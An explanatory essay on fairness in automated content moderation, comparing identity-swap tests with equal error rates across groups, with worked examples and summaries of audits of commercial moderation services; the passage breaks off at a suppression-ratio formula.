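# Fairness definitions for content moderation: equal treatment of swapped group identities versus equal error rates across groups

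## What "unbiased" can mean for a moderation system

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a set of rules and removing, hiding or reviewing what breaks them. On most large platforms, software now does some or all of this work. Many of the rules exist to protect social groups from abuse, so it matters whether the software treats those groups alike. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) described a model that did not. They trained it to score comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning roughly the kind of rudeness that drives people out of a discussion. The model gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02.

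Hardly anyone would defend that result, but critics can object to it in two ways. One objection is that the sentences differ by a single word, and that this word should not matter. Comparing the two scores is enough to support this objection. The other is that "Some people are gay" is harmless, so flagging it is a mistake, and that such mistakes mostly affect comments that mention gay people. Testing for that pattern requires a whole collection of comments, not just one pair of sentences. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) had already found signs of it in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. Their early toxicity models gave high scores to plainly harmless statements, such as "I am a gay man", that contained certain group terms (words that name a social group, such as "women", "Muslims" or "gay").

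### From text to verdict

A moderation classifier is a program that scores a text for breaking a rule and flags it when the score passes a threshold. OpenAI runs a free one that any developer can use. It takes a text or an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, hate and self-harm, along with a true-or-false flag for each. The developer then decides what to do, such as hiding the post, passing it to a human reviewer or acting against the account. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

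A moderation model learns to score comments from labeled examples, so it picks up whatever wording tends to go with the labels. Dixon and colleagues trained their model on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each marked by human raters as toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. This false link between group terms and toxicity remains a problem, and it is the starting point of *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026).

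Perspective API, the best-known scorer, is a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It gives each comment a score between 0 and 1, which can be mistaken for the probability that the comment is toxic. Jigsaw scaled the scores to an artificial collection of comments, half of them toxic and half not, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of comments with that score on a real forum are toxic.

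The threshold for flagging a post matters as well. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran an openly available toxicity model on texts in African American English and Standard American English, and the average score was 1.8 times as high for African American English. Suppose a harmless post scores 0.45 in Standard American English and 0.81 in African American English. With a threshold of 0.7, the program flags only the African American English version. It flags neither at 0.9 and both at 0.4. Ghimire argues that the seemingly neutral choice of threshold is the more worrying harm. This is slightly overstated, because no threshold could separate the two versions if their scores were equal.

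How much harm a flag does also depends on what the site does with it. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that gives a high score to every comment containing the word "gay". If a site deletes high-scoring comments, people will struggle to discuss any topic that requires the word. But if a site reviews all comments before publishing them and starts with the high scores, the comments containing "gay" will appear sooner and other comments will be delayed.

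A chat model such as ChatGPT instead moderates through the answers it writes. It may refuse outright, or it may soften its reply by leaving out the dangerous part or adding a warning. One sample prompt in OpenAI's documentation directs the model to respond to a user who wants instructions for making a weapon with "a brief refusal" and to offer "a safer alternative". Such a refusal has no score for an outsider to read and no threshold to adjust. An auditor therefore has to read the answers and sort them, and a partial answer is harder to sort than a flag.

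### Counting the mistakes

A classifier makes a false positive when it flags an acceptable text and a false negative when it passes a text that breaks the rule. For a chat model, the equivalents are refusing a request it should have answered and answering one it should have refused. The counts below are invented, but a tenth of the comments break the rule, which is close to the 9.6% that were toxic in a test set Dixon and colleagues drew from Wikipedia.

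| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks the rule | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- **Base rate**: the share of all texts that break the rule. Here it is 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- **False positive rate**: the share of acceptable texts that the program wrongly flags. Here it is 45 of 900, or 5%.
- **False negative rate**: the share of rule-breaking texts that the program misses. Here it is 20 of 100, or 20%.
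- **Precision**: the share of flagged texts that do break the rule. Here it is 80 of 125, or 64%.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to mix up. This program flags only 5% of the acceptable comments, yet 36% of the comments it flags are acceptable, because acceptable comments far outnumber abusive ones. Overall accuracy is less useful than either figure. The program classifies 935 of the 1,000 comments correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 900 correctly while catching no abuse. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, make the same point with a predictor that never predicts a fatal traffic accident.

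The base rate of toxicity can differ greatly between group terms. Dixon and colleagues' data imply that comments containing "gay" were toxic six times as often as comments in general. If the overall base rate was about the same in the training comments as in the test set, well over half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic. Comments containing "atheist" were toxic slightly less often than average.

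The two kinds of mistake also hurt people in different ways. In *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial moderation services, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) point out that false positives limit what people can say, while false negatives leave people exposed to hate speech. Raising the threshold makes the program flag fewer acceptable texts but miss more abuse, and lowering it does the reverse. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, add that both mistakes can affect the same community. A platform that lowers its sensitivity to stop flagging the ordinary speech of a dialect also lowers its protection for the people who speak it. The false positive rate alone is therefore a poor guide, since a program that flags nothing written in some language has a rate of zero for that language but protects none of its speakers.

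### The two definitions

The complaint about the changed word leads to the swap test, which is a check of whether the verdict changes when only the group term in a text is replaced. Garg and colleagues call the requirement counterfactual token fairness. Write f(x) for the score of a text x, and x′ for the same text with another group term in it. The classifier is fair in this sense if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

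for every text and every swap, where ε is a small tolerance that the tester picks. The two sentences from 2018 are 0.96 apart, so the model fails at any tolerance worth the name. (The average of such differences over many texts is the swap gap.) Companies that sell or give away classifiers use the idea too. In OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company concedes that its models "may also suffer from counterfactual bias".

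The complaint about mistakes leads to equal error rates, the requirement that the false positive rate and the false negative rate be the same for every group. Write Y = 1 for a text that breaks the rule and Y = 0 for an acceptable one, Ŷ = 1 for a text that the program flags and Ŷ = 0 for one that it passes, and A for the group. Then for any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

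P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

The top line means that an acceptable text is equally likely to be wrongly flagged in both groups. The bottom line means that a rule-breaking text is equally likely to be missed. Much of the literature calls this equalized odds. Barocas and colleagues call it separation, and they defend it as a way of asking whom the mistakes harm. Suppose the table above described comments about Christians, and the same program wrongly flagged 90 of 900 acceptable comments about Muslims. The false positive rates would be 5% for comments about Christians and 10% for comments about Muslims, and the program would be unfair by this definition however it treated any single pair of sentences.

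The formula for the swap test does not include the true label Y, so a tester can compare two versions of a text without deciding whether the text is acceptable. The tester can also use sentences that nobody ever posted. But without Y, the test cannot distinguish a good classifier from a useless one, since a program that gives every text a score of 0.5 passes perfectly.

Comparing error rates across two groups requires correctly labeled real texts for each group, but the labels come from people, who have their own biases. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues found that raters' toxicity labels in several widely used datasets correlated with features of African American English. A classifier that reproduced those labels could have equal measured error rates and still flag harmless posts in that dialect more often, because each harmless post that raters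 had labeled toxic would count as a correct detection.

The two piles will also differ in more than the group they mention. People write different things about gay people than about straight people, and one pile may be harder to judge. The swap test avoids this by holding the rest of the sentence fixed. Garg and colleagues note that a classifier may satisfy one definition while failing the other completely, so neither measurement can replace the other. Some papers now report both, as *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) does for classifiers of Dutch text.

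### Whose group?

Neither formula specifies whose group is meant. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, distinguish between the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking. The distinction also applies to other groups. In moderation, "group" may refer to the people a text talks about, its author or, with a chat model, the user.

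The swap test works best for the people a text talks about, because the text contains a group term to replace. Error rates can also be compared across these groups, since a tester can sort real comments by the group terms in them. Dixon and colleagues focused on the content of comments partly because information about who wrote or read them is often unavailable. Testers still need to choose swaps carefully. OpenAI's rules class hateful content about a religion as hate but hateful content about chess players as harassment, so changing "Muslims" to "chess players" ought to change the scores.

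Equal error rates are better suited than identity swaps to measuring bias against a post's author. A post in African American English may contain no group term to swap, and rewriting the whole post risks changing its meaning. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on the skewed datasets labelled tweets in African American English, and tweets by people who identified themselves as African American, offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Strictly, this is a difference in how often the models flag tweets. To measure a difference in error rates, a researcher needs labels free of the raters' own biases.

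Another possible test keeps the text fixed and changes only its author. Perspective API would pass automatically because it receives only the text, but passing would mean little. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues count the lack of information about the speaker among the tool's main faults, because the meaning of a sentence depends on who says it and to whom. For example, a slur can be an attack when a stranger uses it, but friends who belong to the group it refers to can use it affectionately with each other.

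With a chat model, the user may state a group in the request ("I'm a Muslim woman, and..."), or a name may suggest one. A swap test suits this case because it changes only what the model receives about the user, keeps the rest of the request word for word, and compares the answers. Error rates can in principle be compared across groups too, but this requires real requests from each group, private information about the users, and labels for which requests the model should have refused.

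People can easily confuse the user's group with the group the request is about, but anyone can ask for a joke about women. A model might treat male and female users alike and still refuse jokes about women more often than jokes about men. A tester who varied only the user's gender would miss this difference.

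## The swap test: does the verdict change when only the group term changes?

In a swap test, the tester chooses a list of group terms, makes copies of each text that replace the original term with others from the list, runs every copy through the classifier, and averages the differences in score.

Garg and colleagues used the same 50 terms as Dixon and colleagues. For each pair of terms, their method exchanges the two wherever they occur, so "Muslims hate Jews" becomes "Jews hate Muslims". Texts without any term from the list drop out. A single swap that changes the score by more than the tolerance ε is enough to fail their definition of fairness, however well the classifier does on the rest. The swap gap is a milder measure, because it averages over the swapped versions. If f(x) is the score of a text x and Φ(x) is the set of its swapped versions, then

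gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x)

The gap for a collection is the average of gap(x) over every text that has swapped versions. Garg and colleagues published their original model's scores for five versions of "Some people are ___", enough to work out a gap by hand.

| Term in the sentence | Score | Differences from the other four scores | Swap gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.96, 0.70, 0.52, 0.94 | 0.78 |
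| straight | 0.02 | 0.96, 0.26, 0.44, 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.70, 0.26, 0.18, 0.24 | 0.345 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.52, 0.44, 0.18, 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Christian | 0.04 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.24, 0.42 | 0.405 |

The average of the last column is 0.468, but it depends heavily on the list of terms. Without "gay", the gap over the remaining four sentences is only 0.26. A long list can also hide a serious problem. Suppose a classifier gives a sentence a score of 0.02 with each of 49 terms and 0.98 with the fiftieth. Only 49 of the 1,225 possible pairs differ, so the gap is below 0.04, even though the classifier treats one group far worse than the others. And because the gap ignores the sign of each difference, a tester has to check the individual scores to see which group is treated worse.

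### A changed score and a changed verdict

As in the dialect example, a difference in score affects a post only if the threshold lies between the two scores. But the swap gap depends only on the size of the difference. With a threshold of 0.7, a shift from 0.20 to 0.30 adds as much to the gap as a shift from 0.65 to 0.75, though only the second changes the verdict.

For the five sentences in the table, how often the verdicts differ depends on the threshold. At 0.7, the classifier flags only the sentence about gay people, so the verdicts differ in four of the ten possible pairs. At 0.4, it also flags the sentence about Muslims, and the verdicts differ in six pairs. At 0.99, it flags nothing, so the verdicts always agree, but the swap gap is still 0.468.

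Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, measured changes in both score and verdict. They collected 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, all containing a pronoun such as "he" or "she", and replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures. A toxicity model's highest and lowest scores for the same comment were 0.10 to 0.12 apart on average. Of the comments that the model flagged with the pronoun, with a name, or with both, it flagged roughly 10% to 40% in only one version, depending on the threshold. This share can be large even when scores shift only slightly, because it excludes the many harmless comments that the model passes in both versions. The names also tended to change the score more in comments that had originally scored low.

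*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) accepts that users notice only the score changes near a site's threshold. It still recommends examining all score changes, because sites use different thresholds and a large change can point to a bias before it affects anyone. A tester who wants to know how a particular site affects its users should count the verdicts that change at that site's threshold.

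### Ways of making the swapped texts

The simplest source of test sentences is a template, a sentence with a blank for different group terms. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* uses short phrases such as "hug [identity term]" and "destroy [identity term]". The rest of the phrase determines whether it is toxic, and a program can produce thousands of these phrases. However, real comments are longer and messier, and small changes to a template can change the result.

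In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested whether rewording a template changes the measured bias. In one experiment, they used a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative in tone. They took seven templates that other researchers had used to compare sentences about men and women, and wrote 40 new versions with the same meaning. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". Thirteen of the new versions led to a different conclusion about gender bias, including one that reversed the direction of the bias.

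Newer models are sensitive to wording too. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) had chat models rate places on questions such as how intelligent the people who live there are. When places were identified by coordinates, reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusals to rate intelligence from 10% to 61%. A tester who tried only one of the two scales would not have seen how much the model's refusals depend on wording.

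Swapping group terms in real comments avoids artificial sentences, but automatic replacement can produce nonsense. Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues, in *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, mention "black car" turning into "transgender car". A subtler problem arises when other words in the comment are linked to the group. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Replacing only "Christians" produces "Jews go to church", an odd sentence. If it scores higher than the original, the reason could be the word "Jews" or the strange combination. And if the classifier has learned to treat "temple" as a sign of toxicity, the one-word swap will not detect it. Garg and colleagues limited their measurements to comments of at most ten words, where swaps are more likely to make sense, so they did not test longer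 comments with several linked references.

Names can replace pronouns without breaking the grammar, and they can suggest a nationality, caste or religion in texts that contain no group term. But a famous name also refers to a specific person. Prabhakaran and colleagues' toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the sentence about Timberlake. The two singers differ in race, gender and nationality, among other things, and the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. A name can also determine a sentence's tone. As Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge, a program that judges tone should not give "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" the same score.

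A language model can rewrite the whole comment. Fryer and colleagues gave LaMDA, a Google chat model, real comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". The model could change several linked words at once. In a comment arguing that headscarves are a cultural choice, it replaced "headscarves" with "yarmulkes" and "Muslim woman" with "Jewish man". The result reads naturally, but the gender has changed along with the religion, so a difference in score might be due to gender rather than religion.

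Fryer and colleagues compared this LaMDA-based method with a word list and with deleting the group terms, using 200 comments about Islam. Three of the researchers rated the results. They accepted a new version if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, deserved the same toxicity label and stayed reasonably close to the original meaning. The word list succeeded in 84.5% of cases, LaMDA in 62.3% and deletion in 33%. It helped that the word list also paired "mosque" with "church" and "Koran" with "Bible". For comments about transgender people, the word list succeeded in only 7 of 20 cases. One reason is that people rarely write "cisgender athletes" unless they are discussing transgender athletes, so the swapped version still refers to transgender people.

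LaMDA is far behind current models, so its success rate is out of date, but unwanted changes persist in newer models. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when told to change only the sentiment of a text. They address this by rewriting each text twice. In a swap test, the model would turn a comment about Muslims into one about Jews, then turn that version back into one about Muslims. The tester would compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. Both rewrites would have clean spelling, so the effect of spelling on the score would cancel out.

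Reber and colleagues tested the double rewrite on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, not on moderation classifiers. Their proof also assumes that the language model makes the same unwanted changes in both directions. If it softens insults when it writes about Jews but not when it writes about Muslims, rewriting twice will not remove the error.

### The case for the test

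A swap test avoids the expense of labeling comments, and it works for groups that people rarely mention. A forum may have too few comments about Sikhs to estimate an error rate, but a tester can write as many sentences about them as the test needs.

If two texts differ only in the group term, and the classifier always gives the same text the same score, the group term must be the cause of any difference in their scores.

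Social scientists use the same reasoning to study hiring. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers résumés with stereotypically Black or white names and counted the callbacks. An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice, so the researchers had to compare averages over many applications. A classifier has no memory of earlier text, so a tester can submit both versions and see the effect in each case.

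The swap test also has a moral basis in the old principle that similar cases deserve similar treatment. It is usually hard to decide which cases are similar, but two texts that differ in one word are about as similar as texts can be. Someone whose post was removed can point to a version that stayed up with another group's name in it. That is a more direct complaint than a difference of a few percentage points between two groups' error rates, which doesn't show whether that particular post was treated fairly.

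Anyone who can submit texts and see the scores can run the swap test. Journalists, researchers and users don't need access to the training data, the model's internals or the platform's records. Even if a company refuses to share its error rates, it cannot easily stop outsiders from running a swap test on a public tool.

### What a pass leaves open

A classifier that flags everything or nothing is useless, but it passes every swap test. Zeng and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained a model to ignore group terms. Its swap gap was close to zero, but only because it labeled most comments non-toxic. GPT-6 Luna similarly had a near-zero social bias score in *Seeing Is Locating* because it rated almost every place around 5.0 on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. Giving similar ratings may be a sensible way to answer a question about which places have intelligent people, but the bias score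 alone would not show that the model barely distinguished between places.

The risk is greatest when a developer makes reducing the gap a goal. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges of implicit hate speech. In one example, a model scored the same sentence 0.88 when it was about Black people, 0.69 when it was about white people and 0.82 when it was about immigrants. Their method then tells the model to reassess such cases and keep the scores within 0.02 of each other. The new scores were 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73, which Ren and colleagues count as a reduction in bias. But with a threshold of 0.8, the original scores flag the sentence about Black people and the one about immigrants, while the new scores flag none of the three. If the sentence is hateful, the reassessment removes protection from two groups without adding any for the third.

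Ren and colleagues' main results have the same weakness. Their instruction also tells the model to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the scores in turn, so that the scores are not exactly equal. Those three numbers have a variance of 0.000067, and most of the variances reported after applying the method lie between 0.00006 and 0.00008. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the models followed the instruction. It does not measure whether their judgments of hate speech became more accurate.

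Even a useful classifier can pass the swap test while making more errors on comments about one group. Garg and colleagues point out that two groups may come up in different kinds of comments. A classifier could be right about the comments that mention one group and wrong about those that mention the other, and still give every comment the same score as its swapped versions. For example, it might misjudge arguments about immigration law, whichever nationality they name. If most of the comments about Mexicans on a site concern immigration law and few of those about Canadians do, most of the mistakes will be on comments about Mexicans.

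Passing the swap test shows equal treatment only for the group terms and texts tested. A small gap between the two versions' results is sometimes a fault, because some swaps change a sentence's meaning so much that the versions should get different verdicts.

### Changing a word and changing a person

The swap test is a simplified relative of an idea about people. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction about someone fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Write A for the person's group, X for the other observed facts about them, U for background factors that do not depend on the group, and Ŷ for the prediction. The requirement for every prediction y and every other group a′ is

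P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means setting the group to a given value and letting the consequences follow. The researcher estimates U from what is known about the person, changes A, and then works out what X and the prediction would have been. This requires a model of what causes what. The main difference from a swap test is that X can change as well.

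Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurance example in which aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of a certain race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's liking for red cars equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to this race. A member of this race with an aggressiveness of 2 then has a liking of 3.

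The swap test and Kusner and colleagues' definition of fairness disagree about each of two insurers. The first sets its price only by how much a driver likes red cars. Changing only the race on the application form leaves the price the same, so this insurer passes the swap test. But the driver is charged for a liking of 3, which would have been 2 if the driver had been a member of another race, so the price is unfair by Kusner and colleagues' definition. The second insurer subtracts 1 for members of the driver's race and charges for the result, 2, which is the driver's true aggressiveness. This price is fair by their definition, because the driver would have paid the same as a member of another race. But changing only the race on the form removes the subtraction and raises the price, so this insurer fails the swap test.

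In moderation, a word such as "mosque" or a feature of dialect corresponds to the red car. A classifier that ignores the word "Muslim" but penalizes "mosque" is like the first insurer.

Several scholars doubt that anyone can change a person's race or sex, even in imagination, while leaving the rest of the person the same. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue that imagining such a change often depends on an incoherent theory of social categories. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, so a researcher cannot change sex on its own. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) concludes that researchers cannot identify discrimination from cause and effect alone, and also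 need an account of what the categories mean in a society and a moral theory of fair treatment.

Garg and colleagues cite Kohler-Hausmann's objection and reply that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity. The reply is sound, because a test can determine whether replacing "straight" with "gay" raises a score without settling what race or sex is. But the result only describes how a system responds to a word, and the people who run these tests usually want to know how it treats a group.

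Weinberger argues that researchers can learn about racial discrimination by changing the name on a résumé, because employers take the name as a signal of race, even if nobody can change race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, question how well such a signal isolates race. Someone who perceives a person's race may also form beliefs about that person's income or criminal record. A researcher who keeps those other features equal has already decided which of them a fair decision-maker may consider. They argue that researchers should state and defend these decisions, without concluding that tests of discrimination are impossible. In a swap test, one such decision is whether to change "church" to "temple" when changing "Christians" to "Jews".

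## Equal error rates: do mistakes fall evenly on every group?

To compare error rates, a tester takes a large collection of texts, sorts them by group and counts how often the classifier gets each group's texts wrong. The tester doesn't change the texts, so there is no need to decide whether "church" should become "temple". But the tester has to know which texts break the rule, and this requirement causes many of the problems with this definition.

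Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named the requirement equalized odds and defined it in general form as the verdict Ŷ being independent of the group A given the true label Y.

Equalized odds was proposed as a replacement for demographic parity, which requires a classifier to flag the same share of every group's texts. Even a perfect classifier can fail that requirement. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues published 1.8 million forum comments that human raters had labeled for toxicity. The raters judged 28.4% of the comments that mention gay or lesbian people toxic, against 8.0% of all comments. A classifier that agreed with every label would violate demographic parity because it would flag the two sets at these different rates. It would still satisfy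 equalized odds because it would make no mistakes on either set.

A classifier that flags everything has equal error rates across groups and passes every swap test, so a tester has to check separately whether the classifier can tell violating posts from acceptable ones.

### Who pays for each mistake

Wrongful flags and missed abuse can both discourage people from taking part. In their audit of commercial moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that disabled people censor themselves after a platform wrongly removes their posts, and that people may quit a platform that leaves them exposed to abuse.

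Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker requirement, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who deserve the good outcome. Among borrowers who would repay a loan, for example, each group should have the same chance of getting one. In moderation, the good outcome for writers is that an acceptable post stays up, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. Targets of abuse benefit when the abuse comes down, so for them it means equal false negative rates. A platform could reasonably compare false positive rates across groups of writers and false negative rates across groups of targets.

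### What it takes to equalize the rates

Hardt and colleagues worked out how to equalize the error rates of a finished classifier without retraining it. Suppose the invented program, which wrongly flags 5% of acceptable comments about Christians and 10% of those about Muslims, misses 20% of the abuse against each group. An operator who has only the program's verdicts can adjust these rates only by reversing some verdicts at random. Reversing 1.3% of the flags and 5.3% of the passes on comments about Christians raises their false positive rate to 10% and keeps their false negative rate at 20%. This equalizes the rates by making the program worse for Christians, without improving it for Muslims.

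The operator could instead cancel half of the flags on comments about Muslims. The false positive rate for those comments would fall to 5%, but the system would miss 60% of the abuse against Muslims. Equal error rates would then require it to miss 60% of the abuse against Christians too.

With scores, the operator can set a different threshold for each group. This usually loses less accuracy than randomly reversing decisions, but it conflicts with the swap test. If the threshold is 0.7 for comments about Christians and 0.8 for comments about Muslims, a comment that scores 0.75 with either word is flagged only when it is about Christians.

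Hardt and colleagues see the lost accuracy as an incentive to collect better data, because a company whose classifier works badly for one group has to accept worse results overall until it has better data on that group. The argument is convincing for a bank, which loses money on its own bad decisions, but weaker for a platform, because most of the harm from a wrongly deleted post or a missed threat falls on its users.

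The definition uses only the labels, the groups and the verdicts, so it picks up mistakes from any source. A classifier that penalizes "mosque" can pass a swap test on the word "Muslim", but its false positives will still show up in the error rates for comments about Muslims. But the rates don't show what caused the mistakes. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can produce identical statistics.

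### Turning error rates into a measure of bias

With fifty group terms there are fifty false positive rates to compare. Dixon and colleagues condense them into one number by adding up each term's distance from the overall rate:

false positive gap = sum of |FPR − FPR_t| over all terms t

Here FPR is the false positive rate on the whole test set, and FPR_t is the rate on texts containing the term t. The false negative gap is calculated the same way from false negative rates. Suppose the acceptable sentences in a test set are split equally among sentences about gay people, Muslims and Christians, and a classifier wrongly flags 24%, 4% and 2% of them. The overall rate is 10%, so the false positive gap is 0.14 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.28. Half of that total comes from the sentences about Muslims and Christians, which the classifier wrongly flags less often than average. As with the swap gap, readers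 cannot tell from the total which group is worse off.

Dixon and colleagues tested their Wikipedia model on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, such as "I am [term]" and "I hate all [term]". They set the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments. The false positive gap was 74.13. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to balance the terms that appeared most disproportionately in toxic comments, and the gap fell to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. The false negative gap also fell with the chosen passages, from 36.73 to 30.73.

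The gaps for about fifty terms, each at most 1, cannot add up to 74 in a single run. Dixon and colleagues trained each model ten times, so the totals presumably cover all ten runs. If so, the average false positive gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11.

### Measures that need no threshold

Researchers often use AUC to avoid picking a threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means every toxic text scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

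Computing AUC separately for each group can miss bias between groups. Dixon and colleagues describe an imaginary model that gives much higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall". The model ranks comments equally well within each set, so both AUCs are 0.93. To catch this bias, they proposed pinned AUC, which is computed on each group's comments mixed with a sample of all comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues later showed in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) that pinned AUC can overstate or understate bias when the share of toxic comments differs between groups.

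In *Nuanced Metrics*, Borkan and colleagues replaced it with five measures. The first is the ordinary AUC within the group. The second compares the group's harmless comments with everyone else's toxic ones, and a low value suggests false positives. The third compares the group's toxic comments with everyone else's harmless ones, and a low value suggests missed abuse. The last two compare the group's harmless comments with other harmless comments, and its toxic comments with other toxic comments, to check whether the group's scores are generally higher or lower.

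They tried these on template sentences with an early and a later version of Perspective API. In the early version, a harmless sentence containing "lesbian" scored below a toxic sentence about someone else only 67% of the time. In the later version it did so 98% of the time, but harmless sentences containing "lesbian" still scored higher than other harmless sentences about 91% of the time.

That remaining difference can affect users. Suppose harmless comments generally score between 0.1 and 0.3 but score between 0.5 and 0.6 when they mention lesbians, and all toxic comments score above 0.8. Every AUC is then 1. A site with a threshold of 0.7 makes no mistakes, but a more cautious site with a threshold of 0.4 flags every harmless comment that mentions lesbians and no other harmless comment.

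AUC can also hide how poorly a threshold works for a particular set of texts. On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written hate speech that avoids slurs, Hartmann and colleagues measured an AUC of 82.9% for Perspective API. At the threshold they used, the API wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the acceptable texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. AUC is useful for developers who want to know whether a good threshold exists, but people affected by a site's decisions need the error rates at the threshold the site uses.

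### What audits of commercial services found

Hartmann and colleagues tested five services between March and August 2024, using four datasets that were half hateful and half acceptable. The table gives the error rates for two of the datasets, Civil Comments and the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Civil Comments consists of long comments with mostly open abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on implied stereotypes.

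| Service | Civil Comments: false positives | Civil Comments: false negatives | Social Bias: false positives | Social Bias: false negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

All five missed more of the implied hate than of the open abuse. Perspective API's low false positive rate on Civil Comments calls for some caution, because Jigsaw published both the dataset and the tool.

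Error rates sometimes differed greatly between groups. ToxiGen contained 200 hateful and 200 acceptable texts about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the acceptable texts, a false positive rate of at least 92.5%. Across the board, the services often flagged acceptable texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people and often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. The abstract names LGBTQIA+ people as the least protected against implied hate, but the group results give more prominence to disabled, Asian and Latino people.

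Some of these group comparisons rest on few texts. The Civil Comments sample had only 130 comments about Latino people, 65 of them acceptable. A measured false positive rate of 10% on 65 comments has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so small gaps between groups could be due to chance.

Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of 928 false positives. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's sample and 6% of Perspective API's. Other false positives replied to hate speech or used slurs that members of the group had reclaimed. Members of the groups the rules are supposed to protect are the most likely to write such posts.

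Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at false positives. They ran seven datasets through Perspective API, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, and two language models acting as moderators, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama Guard. About 544,000 of the texts were comments, tweets and other short texts typical of moderation studies. Another 24,000 were closer to what people write with a chatbot, including summaries of films and television episodes. The study covered nine groups: women, men, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and people with disabilities.

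Their measure of speech suppression is a ratio:

suppression of group i = false positive rate for texts about group i / overall false positive rate

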